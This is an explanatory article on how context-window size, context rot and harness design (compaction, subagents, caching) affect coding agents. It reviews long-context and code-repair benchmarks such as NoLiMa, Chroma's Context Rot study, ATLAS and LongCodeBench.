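# Context length and coding ability in language models: what the window limits and what the harness limits

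## What a context window is, what a harness does, and what is disputed

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at a time, measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token may be a short word, a piece of a long one or a single bracket. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words. The window has to hold everything the model should use to compose an answer: the instructions, the question, any accompanying documents, and the answer itself as it grows. The model retains nothing between calls, so any text that still matters has to be included again.

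Coding agents made this limit a daily problem for programmers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A coding agent's tools open files, search a repository, edit code and run tests. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that supplies the tools, carries out the actions and decides what text each call to the model contains. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Earendil's Pi. Developers can run the same model in different harnesses. When an agent loses track of a long job, there are at least three possible causes: a window too small for the job, a model that handles long text badly, and a harness that filled the window with the wrong things. People who build and use these agents disagree about which matters most.

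### The agent loop

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the loop request by request. The harness first sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, project files such as AGENTS.md (where developers write down conventions for agents), and the user's message. The model may reply with a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file". The model cannot open files itself, so the harness carries out the request, adds the call and its result to the end of the record, and sends the entire record back. The model rereads it all and either calls another tool or finishes. This record is called the transcript, and in the basic loop it only gets longer.

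The transcript also doesn't start empty. In an example from the programming site Code with Andrea, a fresh Claude Code session held 14,500 tokens before the user typed anything. Connections to outside services add more, because the harness has to describe their tools to the model. *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a guide from the software vendor Unblocked, estimates that one connection can take about a fifth of a 200,000-token window.

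Because the harness sends the whole transcript every time, the text that the model processes over a session is much larger than the transcript at the end of it. Eisele (2026), in *More Context, More Cost?*, works through a session of twenty requests. The first contains 10,000 tokens and each later one adds another 10,000, so the last contains 200,000. Request number *k* carries 10,000 × *k* tokens, and the total over *n* requests is

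10,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2,

which for twenty requests gives 2.1 million input tokens, more than ten times the final transcript. At the price Eisele used, $2 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the input alone costs $4.20. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of requests: a session of forty would send 8.2 million tokens.

Caching removes most of this cost. Providers store the beginning of a request and charge less when the next one starts with the same text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's prices as $10 per million fresh input tokens, $1 per million cached tokens and $12.50 per million tokens written to the cache. Eisele's session would cost $21 at the full rate. If all the repeated text came from the cache, rereading 1.9 million tokens would cost $1.90 and storing 200,000 new ones would cost $2.50, for a total of $4.40. Caching changes only the price, so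 the twentieth request still puts 200,000 tokens in the model's context window.

### Overflow and context rot

Two different things can go wrong as the transcript grows, and discussions of "running out of context" often mix them up.

Overflow happens when the transcript no longer fits in the window. The provider rejects the request with an error, and the session can't continue until the harness drops or shortens something. Whether a given transcript overflows depends only on the size of the window. Eisele's session would overflow a 32,000-token window at the fourth request and a 128,000-token window at the thirteenth, while a million-token window would hold about a hundred requests of the same kind. Some chat applications hide overflow from the user. According to AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells a browser extension for Google's Gemini models, the oldest part of an overlong Gemini conversation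 drops out of the model's context.

Context rot is the fall in a model's performance as its input grows, and it begins before the window is full. It produces no error message, so when the agent forgets an instruction, repeats a failed attempt or misquotes a function, the user may put that down to bad luck. Anthropic's engineers describe the decline as gradual, with no sudden drop at any particular length. A model's usable context for a task is the longest input on which it still performs about as well as on short input, and this can be much smaller than the window.

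The phrase "context rot" comes from a June 2025 comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Workaccount2 (2025) complained that models "poison their own context" and proposed the phrase for the way their output gets worse as the context grows, especially when it fills with distractions and dead ends. Workaccount2 added that with Gemini 2.5 the rot showed from about 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. Much of the later argument concerns how much of the damage comes from distractions and dead ends and how much from length alone. The database company Chroma took up the phrase that summer for a study that tried to measure the effect of length.

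Anthropic's explanation of why length matters starts from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which every token can attend to every other. A text of *n* tokens has about *n*² pairs, so going from 10,000 tokens to 200,000 multiplies the pairs by four hundred, from 100 million to 40 billion, and the model has to find the few that bear on its next step. Anthropic adds that models see fewer long texts than short ones in training, and that one common technique for extending a window, which adapts a model to positions beyond those it learned on, makes the model somewhat less precise about where a token stands. This explains why context rot might occur, but the pair count alone does not predict how much accuracy a given model loses, or whether more training on long texts would restore it.

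Harness developers have several ways of keeping a transcript short. Elision replaces old tool results with short placeholders. Compaction is any shortening of the transcript that lets the work continue, including elision, deletion and written summaries, though Earendil and many users use the word to mean a summary. A context reset ends the session and starts a new one with an empty transcript, working from notes or files the old session left. A subagent is a separate model session that receives one subtask and returns only its result. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens or more on a search and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Products combine these methods. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next in Codex and search the old windows for an earlier requirement or test result, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer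 Use* (2026).

### Window sizes in late 2026

*The State of Context Engineering* (2026), by Drew Breunig, a writer on AI engineering, describes how context windows grew quickly and then levelled off. When Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, it compared the model's million-token window with 32,000 tokens for its previous model, 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Many developers then hoped to put everything into the window and let the model sort it out. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered ten million tokens, but it was hard to run and never caught on. The leading models of late 2026 all have windows of about one million tokens.

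| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest single reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (an older model) | 200,000 | 32,000 |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, the Astra figures from OpenAI and the Gemini 4 figures from AI Toolbox. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same 1,048,576 tokens of input for a smaller model. The reply counts against the window, so OpenAI limits Astra's input to 922,000 tokens, which leaves 128,000 of the 1,050,000-token window for the reply.

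Users often get less than these numbers. AI Toolbox reports that the Gemini app gives people without a paid plan 32,000 tokens and reserves the full million for the two most expensive plans. OpenAI doubles Astra's input price for the entire request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so developers have a financial reason to stay well short of the full window, however well the model handles longer prompts.

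In December 2026, Claude Code began offering to compact automatically at 400,000 tokens, although some of its models accept a million, according to *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, a blog post by a software developer (Spletzer, 2026). Unblocked reports that automatic compaction on those models previously started at roughly 967,000 tokens. Spletzer treats 400,000 as the budget, leaves the rest for an occasional giant log file, and takes the new option as a sign that Anthropic sees quality decline past some point. That may be right, but the option also saves money on every request, as Spletzer notes, which would be reason enough for a lower threshold.

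### What SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench ask of an agent

Comparisons between coding agents mostly rest on a success rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks whose final result passes tests the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mainly bug reports, from a dozen open-source Python projects such as Django. Human reviewers picked them from a larger collection to remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project from before the maintainers resolved it, and has to resolve it by changing the code. Tests that failed on the old code because of the issue must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. Many of the projects run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so the agent has to search for the few relevant files, and every file it opens goes into the transcript.

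Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line inside a container, an isolated Linux system, and a written goal, such as building a program from source, setting up a server, or training a small model to a required accuracy. Tests then check the final state of the system, regardless of which commands the agent used. These tasks produce long compiler and installer logs, which fill the context window with a different kind of text from source code. The benchmark has gone through several versions, and OpenAI reported a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.0, according to InfoQ.

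On either benchmark, a score measures a model and its harness together, so a ranking that lists only model names leaves out the software that chose what each model read.

### Three views of where the limit lies

Many practitioners think the limit lies in the model. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant aider, wrote in January 2025 that very large windows were not useful in practice for coding. Gauthier found that every model seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. The models stopped following their system prompts and failed to find or copy code correctly. Many aider users had the same complaint.

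By 2026 the usual figure had risen to about 100,000 tokens. Garrit (2026), in *Don't trust large context windows*, divides a session into a "smart zone" and a "dumb zone", with the border near 100,000 tokens whatever the advertised window, and calls big windows mostly a marketing number. Garrit is also wary of automatic compaction because it starts late, when the model writing the summary is already in the dumb zone. Code with Andrea, which sells a toolkit that splits work into short sessions, also puts the border near 100,000 tokens. Matt Pocock, who teaches AI-assisted coding, told a 2026 conference that models get "dumber" at around 40% of the window or around 100,000 tokens, according to notes in *Smart-vs-Dumb Zones*, a personal wiki.

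Pocock's two figures, 40% of the window and 100,000 tokens, agree only for a window of 250,000 tokens. At a million, 40% is 400,000. If usable context is a fixed share of the window, a developer who moves from a 200,000-token model to a million-token one gets five times the working space. If it is a fixed number of tokens, the move only delays overflow. Practitioners often quote the two rules as though they were the same.

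A second view is that the limit comes from what the harness puts in the window. Breunig lists four ways a long context can fail, and only one concerns length itself. In "context distraction", the model relies too heavily on a long transcript and neglects what it learned in training. The other three concern content: the model keeps returning to an error in the context, irrelevant facts influence its answer, or tools and instructions contradict each other. Breunig's favourite example of a recurring error comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. In the 1996 game, a guard lets the player past in return for a drink of lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the drink is tea. Gemini wrongly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. Deleting the error from the context would have fixed this, but a smaller window would not have.

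On this view, good engineering lets a model with a modest usable context do long tasks. Chroma, which sells a database for retrieving text, promoted the idea in *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025), an interview about why the largest gains often come from managing context better. In June 2026, a user called bob1029 described their own setup in the Hacker News discussion of *Don't trust large context windows*, posted there by computersuck (2026). bob1029's harness allows the main session only two tools, one that calls a subagent and one that returns a result. If the main session tries to read a file, it gets an error that repeats the rule. bob1029 claims to work this way for a whole day on a codebase of more than a million lines, and to use as many as 50 million tokens in subagents while the main transcript stays under 100,000.

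According to the third view, training is removing the limit. Anthropic, announcing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, wrote that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and needs less scaffolding than its predecessors. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the Pokémon remake even when their harness gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it from raw screenshots. Since no Claude model takes more than a million tokens at once, the claim about millions must describe work spread over several windows with the help of notes or compaction, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles one very full window. A figure from OpenAI, reported by InfoQ, is more direct evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on MRCR, a test of finding one particular passage among many similar ones in a long conversation, with inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens. However, finding a passage is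 much easier than changing a program. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also describes Astra as generally better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks, but gives no number.

Some developers' experiences support the companies' claims. In the thread that computersuck started, a user called kelnos routinely took Claude Opus past 500,000 tokens, sometimes to 800,000, and noticed problems only above about 900,000. Another user, arcanemachiner, found that the threshold rose with newer models. Opus 4.6 had problems past 200,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 did well up to about 350,000, and Fable did well beyond 400,000. But another user, Bolwin, found Opus making basic recall mistakes below 100,000 tokens and trusted it only up to 60,000. One reader compared the discussion to people tossing coins separately and fighting over the results.

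Apart from the MRCR score, all of this evidence is personal experience. Nobody in the thread ran the same task at two context lengths, and the commenters used different models, codebases and standing instructions. Their token counts aren't directly comparable either, because newer Opus models, as Bolwin remarks, split the same text into more tokens. The most telling observation came from csomar, whose Rust project needs a custom build command. After about 120,000 tokens with the Chinese model GLM, and 200,000 to 300,000 with Opus, the agent stopped using that command and fell back on the standard one. Someone could check for that lapse, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from other changes over a session. By 200,000 tokens, an agent has also accumulated failed attempts and probably reached the harder part of the job.

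The three views predict different results. If the limit is in the model, padding the input with harmless text should lower the success rate in any harness. If the limit is in the harness, changing what the window contains should let the same model do much better with the same window size. If training is removing the limit, newer models should lose less performance than older ones on the same test at the same lengths.

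The views can also overlap, because deciding what to keep is becoming a skill of the model. Cabral (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, compared the usual arrangement, in which the harness summarises the history when the window fills, with one in which the model chooses when to compact and what to remove. On a document research test with a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT 6.1 scored 21% when the harness managed the context and 56% when the model did. The window was the same size in both conditions, so a good part of what looked like a limit of the window came from how the agent used it. But models differed widely in how often and how aggressively they compacted, so a harness that hands over control will help some much more than others.

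## Reading tests in which only the length of the text changes

Since 2023, researchers have tested models without tools or a harness to see whether padding a text lowers their scores. They take a question that a model can answer from a short text, put that text inside a longer one, and ask the question again.

Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test (2023) made the method popular. The tester plants one sentence, the needle, in a long run of unrelated essays, the haystack, and asks a question that the needle answers. The test no longer tells models apart. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Brazilian language models, reports that most current models score above 98%. But the needle usually repeats the question's words, so a model can find it much as a text search would.

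Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, varied the position of the answer. They gave models a question from Google's search logs with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each, exactly one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that passage was at the beginning or end of the list and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and in the worst positions it scored below the 56.1% it reached with no passages. A larger window didn't help, as the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost identical accuracy at each position on inputs that fitted both.

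These results came from inputs of at most a few thousand tokens, on models that are now long out of date. The study isolated the effect of position well, but not that of length as well, because a search system had picked the extra passages for their resemblance to the question, so longer inputs also contained more distraction.

### Questions that share few words with the answer

*NoLiMa* (2025), a benchmark by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes the words shared by the question and the needle. For the question "Which character has been to Helsinki?", the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki to recognise the sentence as the answer. GPT-4o was almost perfect on short texts but scored 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the dozen or so models tested scored less than half of what they had on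 short texts.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber, objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge as well as retrieval. Chroma designed its own experiments to separate the two and ran them on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The company had a commercial interest in the result, because its retrieval database is more useful to customers if long prompts work badly. But it published its code, and researchers without a commercial interest have since found similar losses in performance.

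Chroma used Paul Graham's essays and a collection of AI research papers as haystacks. For each, it wrote one question and eight needles that answer it, in wording that varies from close to the question's to far from it. It measured closeness with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, the essay needles ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. Chroma tested each model on every combination at eight lengths, up to the model's full window, and at 11 positions, for 88 prompts per combination. The needle experiments and their variants took 194,480 calls in total, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

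On short inputs the models did well even when the needle's wording was very different from the question's. As the haystack grew, their scores fell, and they fell faster the less the needle resembled the question. The needle and question were the same at every length, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. Chroma found no notable effect of the needle's position, though Liu and colleagues had found one two years earlier.

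Programmers rarely name the code they want found. For example, a bug report may describe users being logged out at random when the faulty line is in a cookie expiry function that never mentions logging out. Among Chroma's conditions, the closest to this kind of search is a long text in which the question and the relevant passage are worded very differently.

### Distractors and the order of the surrounding text

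Chroma distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are on the same topic as the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The distractors gave advice from a professor, the worst advice from a classmate, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator had since stopped believing. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Two of the four accounted for most of the wrong answers. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

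*UNREAL* (2026), a paper on combining retrieval with long-context reading, reports the same pattern on NoLiMa. When the right passage was always present, passages retrieved by a search interfered more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew.

Coding transcripts naturally contain distractors. After an hour of work, a transcript may hold a function as the agent first read it, two rejected rewrites and the current version, all nearly identical. Only the current version is right, and the others resemble it far more closely than Chroma's distractors resembled the needle.

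Two further experiments changed the haystack itself. In the essay haystack, models found needles about AI papers more easily than needles about writing, which blended in. In the haystack of papers the difference almost vanished, and Chroma draws no general rule from two topics. Chroma then shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text, although one would expect a planted sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation. Shuffling leaves the token count unchanged, so length alone can't explain the scores, even in a test designed around length.

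### Chat histories and copied words

Chroma also ran a more realistic test using LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations. After removing ambiguous items, it kept 306 questions, each with a chat history of about 113,000 tokens. It compared models' scores on these with their scores on "focused" versions of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model family did clearly better on the focused versions. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. For example, when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates, although it did.

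That result is relevant to the 100,000-token rule of thumb but doesn't confirm it. With only two lengths tested, we can't tell where between 300 and 113,000 tokens the loss began. As Chroma points out, the long version also requires a search that the short one doesn't.

In the last experiment, models had to copy a text exactly. The text repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single variant, such as "apples", somewhere inside. Chroma used seven word pairs and twelve lengths from 25 to 10,000 words, and scored each copy by the number of edits needed to turn it into the original, adjusted for length. Every model got worse as the text grew. Gemini models began to insert words that weren't in the input at around 500 to 750 words. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 sometimes refused from about 2,500 words, and Opus once cited copyright. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote that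 it needed a break and might go to the beach. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat the newer Claude models at every length it could write out in full.

The longest of these inputs is a few tens of thousands of tokens, so all of these failures appear well below 100,000 tokens. But the results are hard to interpret because the test measures long writing at least as much as long reading. Copying 10,000 words gives a model 400 times as many chances to make a mistake as copying 25, and a model that loses count gets much of the rest wrong. An agent has a similar problem when it rewrites an entire file to change one line.

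Chroma does not say at what length scores start to fall in its needle experiments. NoLiMa, which reports losses at 32,000 tokens, and a study that appeared three months after Chroma's provide better evidence about short lengths.

### When the model has found everything it needs

A low score on a long text may mean that the model failed to find the evidence, or that it found the evidence but reasoned badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They split short problems into evidence and question and put filler between the two. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, adding up three of 50 listed variables, and HumanEval, in which the model writes small Python functions from descriptions. They separately asked the model to recite the evidence and question, and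 counted a recitation as correct only if every token matched.

With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, as many as without filler, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower. On the variable sums, about 7,000 tokens of filler lowered its accuracy by 59 points from a baseline of 96, and its recitation by 8 points.

Du and colleagues then made the filler progressively less distracting. Replacing the essays with blank space still lowered the scores of both their open models, Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, by at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. Scores still fell by up to 20 points when the evidence was moved next to the question, with all the blank space in front. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it, leaving the same tokens as in the short version but farther apart. Llama's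 HumanEval score then fell by 50 points from 57.3, compared with a drop of 19.4 points with blank space.

If removing the filler entirely hurts more than replacing it with blanks, part of the effect may come from how unusual the input is, since training data rarely contains a jump of 30,000 positions or a page of spaces.

The larger commercial models held up much better. GPT-4o added variables perfectly at every length, and its HumanEval score was unchanged with 15,000 blank tokens and 3.1 points lower with 30,000. Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on the mathematics with padding. But at 30,000 tokens a Claude Sonnet model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, though only 6.0 on the mathematics. Claude's published scores on variable sums and HumanEval are identical to the decimal, which is probably a copying error, so its coding result is best set aside.

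Their remedy resembles a harness's context reset. The model recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On the mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-context test, where its scores were already higher. The method works only if the recitation is right, and Du and colleagues say that it made their open models worse on the long-context test, where the evidence was harder to find.

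### Why length might hurt

Chroma leaves the mechanism open. Other researchers have proposed three explanations, and each has had some testing.

The most common one concerns the arithmetic of attention. For each token it processes, the model scores the tokens it can see for relevance and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of *s* and each of *n* other tokens has a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then

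e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n*).

With *s* = 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. For the token to keep 96% in a text a hundred times longer, its score has to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. If a distractor has the same score as the relevant token, the relevant token gets at most half the weight, however short the text. Real models have many layers and many sets of weights, and can learn larger gaps between scores, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but little information about its size.

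In one test, NoLiMa kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens while the text in front of it grew, so the distance from needle to question stayed the same and only the number of competing tokens changed. Scores on the harder questions still fell. Du and colleagues' test, which put the evidence beside the question, gave a similar result.

However, the models in their masking test still lost accuracy even though masked filler takes no weight, which leaves position as the most likely cause. Most open models mark position by rotating each token's internal representation through an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, and they learn to handle the distances that occur in training. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusted that rotation to suit the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on NoLiMa from 28.5%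 to 46.1%. So position handling does cause some of the loss. But the adjusted model still dropped from 56.5% at 4,000 tokens to 29.1% at 32,000, and the smaller Qwen3-4B ended at 8.3%.

The third explanation is a shortage of long training examples. One of the models in *Lost in the Middle*, MPT-30B, was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, and then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192. Liu and colleagues also tested two models of an older design, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL. The answer's position made little difference to either model's performance when the input was no longer than its training texts. On longer inputs, both did worse when the answer was in the middle. This fits the explanation, but other effects of length could also have caused it. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) intervened directly by training models with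 randomised position numbers, which exposed them to large numbers without requiring equally long texts. Their performance on longer inputs improved. This supports both the position and the training explanation, because the method addresses the problem with position numbers by changing the training.

These experiments used small open models. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish how much long text they train on, so outsiders can't tell which cause dominates in those models, or whether the companies have already removed one.

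### Whether the decline has shrunk

As models neared perfect scores on the needle test, companies moved to harder ones. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the text contains similar pieces of writing that a user requested, such as several formal letters about planning, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, for example the first. The hardest standard version has eight near-identical items. Two other tests require the model to combine information from across the text. In Oolong-Synth, as *TrajLong* (2026) describes it, the model interprets many separate records and answers questions about their totals and distribution. In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of a network's connections and has to identify which points a search would reach.

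In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. They report the area under each model's curve of score against length, once up to 128,000 tokens and once up to a million. The longest interval, from 512,000 to a million, carries about half the weight in the second number. The table gives the average over the three tests.

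| Model | Score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 65.4 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.4 | 58.4 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 23% |

In each family the newer model lost less. Some of the older models' loss is overflow, because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window, and Opus 4.5 has a window of only 200,000 tokens. But every input up to 128,000 tokens fitted, and Opus still gained 20 points at those lengths in one version. Models that reason at length before answering also declined less than others, but Huang and colleagues treat this as a correlation because such models differ in their training too.

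GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have gone further. Besides the 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens, it scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 on OpenAI's eight-item test, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who thinks that OpenAI "may have vanquished" an old weakness. These scores can't be added to the table above because the official MRCR scoring gives partial credit for a near-copy, while Huang and colleagues accepted only exact matches. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an article on a personal site, adds that companies run the test at different reasoning settings, so scores from different companies aren't comparable either.

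The decline on retrieval has shrunk a great deal, and for the best model it is almost gone. The evidence on combining passages is thinner. On a test that gave credit only for finding every relevant passage, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9 up to 128,000 tokens and 30.5 up to a million, yet at the longer range it still scored 98.0 on sorting new items by labelled examples. ATLAS appeared in May 2026 and so doesn't cover Astra. The tests of combining passages also get harder as the text gets longer. Chroma had already noticed this in GraphWalks, where a longer input is a bigger network, and in Oolong a longer text has more records to count. A falling score on these tests therefore reflects both context rot and the extra work.

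### What a retrieval score leaves out for coding

Huang and colleagues also tested code, with questions and repairs from LongCodeBench, a benchmark that puts large parts of a repository into the prompt. Across the 26 models at 128,000 tokens, the rank correlation between retrieval and code was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests and 0 no relation. The correlation between retrieval and multi-step reasoning was 0.86. Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first on retrieval and 22nd on code. Kimi K2.6 scored 35.6 on retrieval and 65.6 on code, while GPT-5.2 scored 88.2 and 41.4.

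The near-zero correlation probably understates how closely retrieval and code scores are related. The code scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 8.9 against 28.6 for retrieval, and came from only 192 items at that length. Chance therefore had more influence on how the models ranked. Even so, choosing a coding model by its MRCR score would have led to a poor choice in several of these cases.

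For nearly all models, code scores also fell less than retrieval scores as the text got longer. Huang and colleagues suggest that code questions depend more on local structure. If so, the needle tests overstate how much a full window hurts coding, at least when the relevant files are already in the prompt and the model answers only once.

Agents work over many turns, where performance drops in other ways. The *FronTalk* benchmark (2026) has models build a web page through a series of requests, in conversations that can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 started well but dropped sharply in later turns, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length. All four still tended to forget, breaking features they had built a few requests earlier. Cutting the history to 10,000 tokens improved Claude Sonnet 4's results, but they remained well below what it scored when it received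 the whole job in a single request.

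## Repairing bugs with whole source files in the prompt

Some researchers test bug repair without a harness. They put a bug report and a lot of source code into one prompt, have the model write a patch in a single reply, and run the project's tests on the patch. The model can't search, open another file or test its patch. If the success rate falls as the amount of code in the prompt grows, the cause must be the model, the code the researchers added, or the design of the test.

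Early models solved too few issues for their results to show much about the effect of context length. *AOCI* (2026), a paper on indexing repositories, reports that Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of issues with 13,000 tokens of code and 1.22% with 50,000 on the original SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn.

### How LongCodeBench fills a prompt

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a million tokens. It has two tasks built from public Python projects, each divided into six brackets by prompt length: 32,000, 64,000, 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 and one million tokens.

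The first task, LongCodeQA, consists of multiple-choice questions. Rando and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick closed GitHub issues that clarify how the code behaves and to turn each into a question with one right answer and three wrong ones. They then had GPT-4 answer the questions without the code and dropped those it got right. About 4% of the issues remained, which gave 443 questions. The prompt contains the question and the whole repository, with the files in alphabetical order. Each question goes into the length bracket that matches the size of its repository, so this task has no padding. The brackets hold 113, 76, 92, 65, 47 and 50 questions, from shortest to longest.

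The second task, LongSWE-Bench, tests bug repair on 100 issues in each bracket. The prompt contains the issue, every file that the developers changed to fix it, and other files picked at random from the same repository until the prompt reaches the target length. A 32,000-token prompt has about 8 files and a million-token prompt about 200. The model must reply with a patch that the version-control tool Git can apply. This format requires the line numbers of each change and exact copies of the lines to remove. An issue counts as solved only if the patch applies and all the issue's tests pass.

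The table gives the percentage of issues that four of the ten models solved and the percentage of questions they answered correctly. A dash means the prompt was too long for the model.

| Model and task | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repair | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, repair | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, repair | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
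| GPT-4.1, repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | 65.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 66.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75.2 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o, questions | 65.5 | 76.3 | 74.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, questions | 72.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

These models are no longer current. On repair, Claude's score fell with each increase in prompt length, while Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to 256,000 tokens and then lost more than two thirds of its score. The four open models solved at most 3% of issues at any length. On the questions, where random guessing would score 25%, the same models' scores barely changed as the prompts grew thirtyfold. The main exceptions were Jamba 1.5, which dropped from 72.8% to 54.2% at 256,000 tokens, and the small Qwen2.5, which dropped from 70.2% to 40.0% at a million.

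### What the fall from 29% to 3% measures

With 100 issues in a bracket, a score of 29% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Chance therefore can't explain Claude's drop, or Gemini's at the longest lengths, but it could explain GPT-4o's drop from 11% to 5%.

However, the brackets don't all contain the same issues. The shortest draws on 12 repositories and the longest on 7, since only big projects can supply a million tokens of code. Rando and colleagues don't say how many issues recur across brackets. Their total of 61 repositories is the sum of the six brackets' counts, so it may include the same project more than once.

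This matters because some projects are much harder to repair than others. In *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, Hrubec and Cito (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SWE-bench Verified with long single prompts. The model solved 72% of the issues from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and 36% of those from the astronomy library astropy, although prompts for both averaged about 97,000 tokens. That 36-point gap is larger than Claude's entire decline, so a change in the mix of projects could have produced much of the decline in LongSWE-Bench or hidden a steeper one.

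Rando and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a 256,000-token window, but Anthropic sold it with 200,000. The prompts for its last score held about 62 files of 4,200 tokens each, or roughly 260,000 tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how they fitted. Some of the drop from 15% to 3% may therefore be due to overflow, in which case the earlier fall from 29% to 15% is better evidence of context rot.

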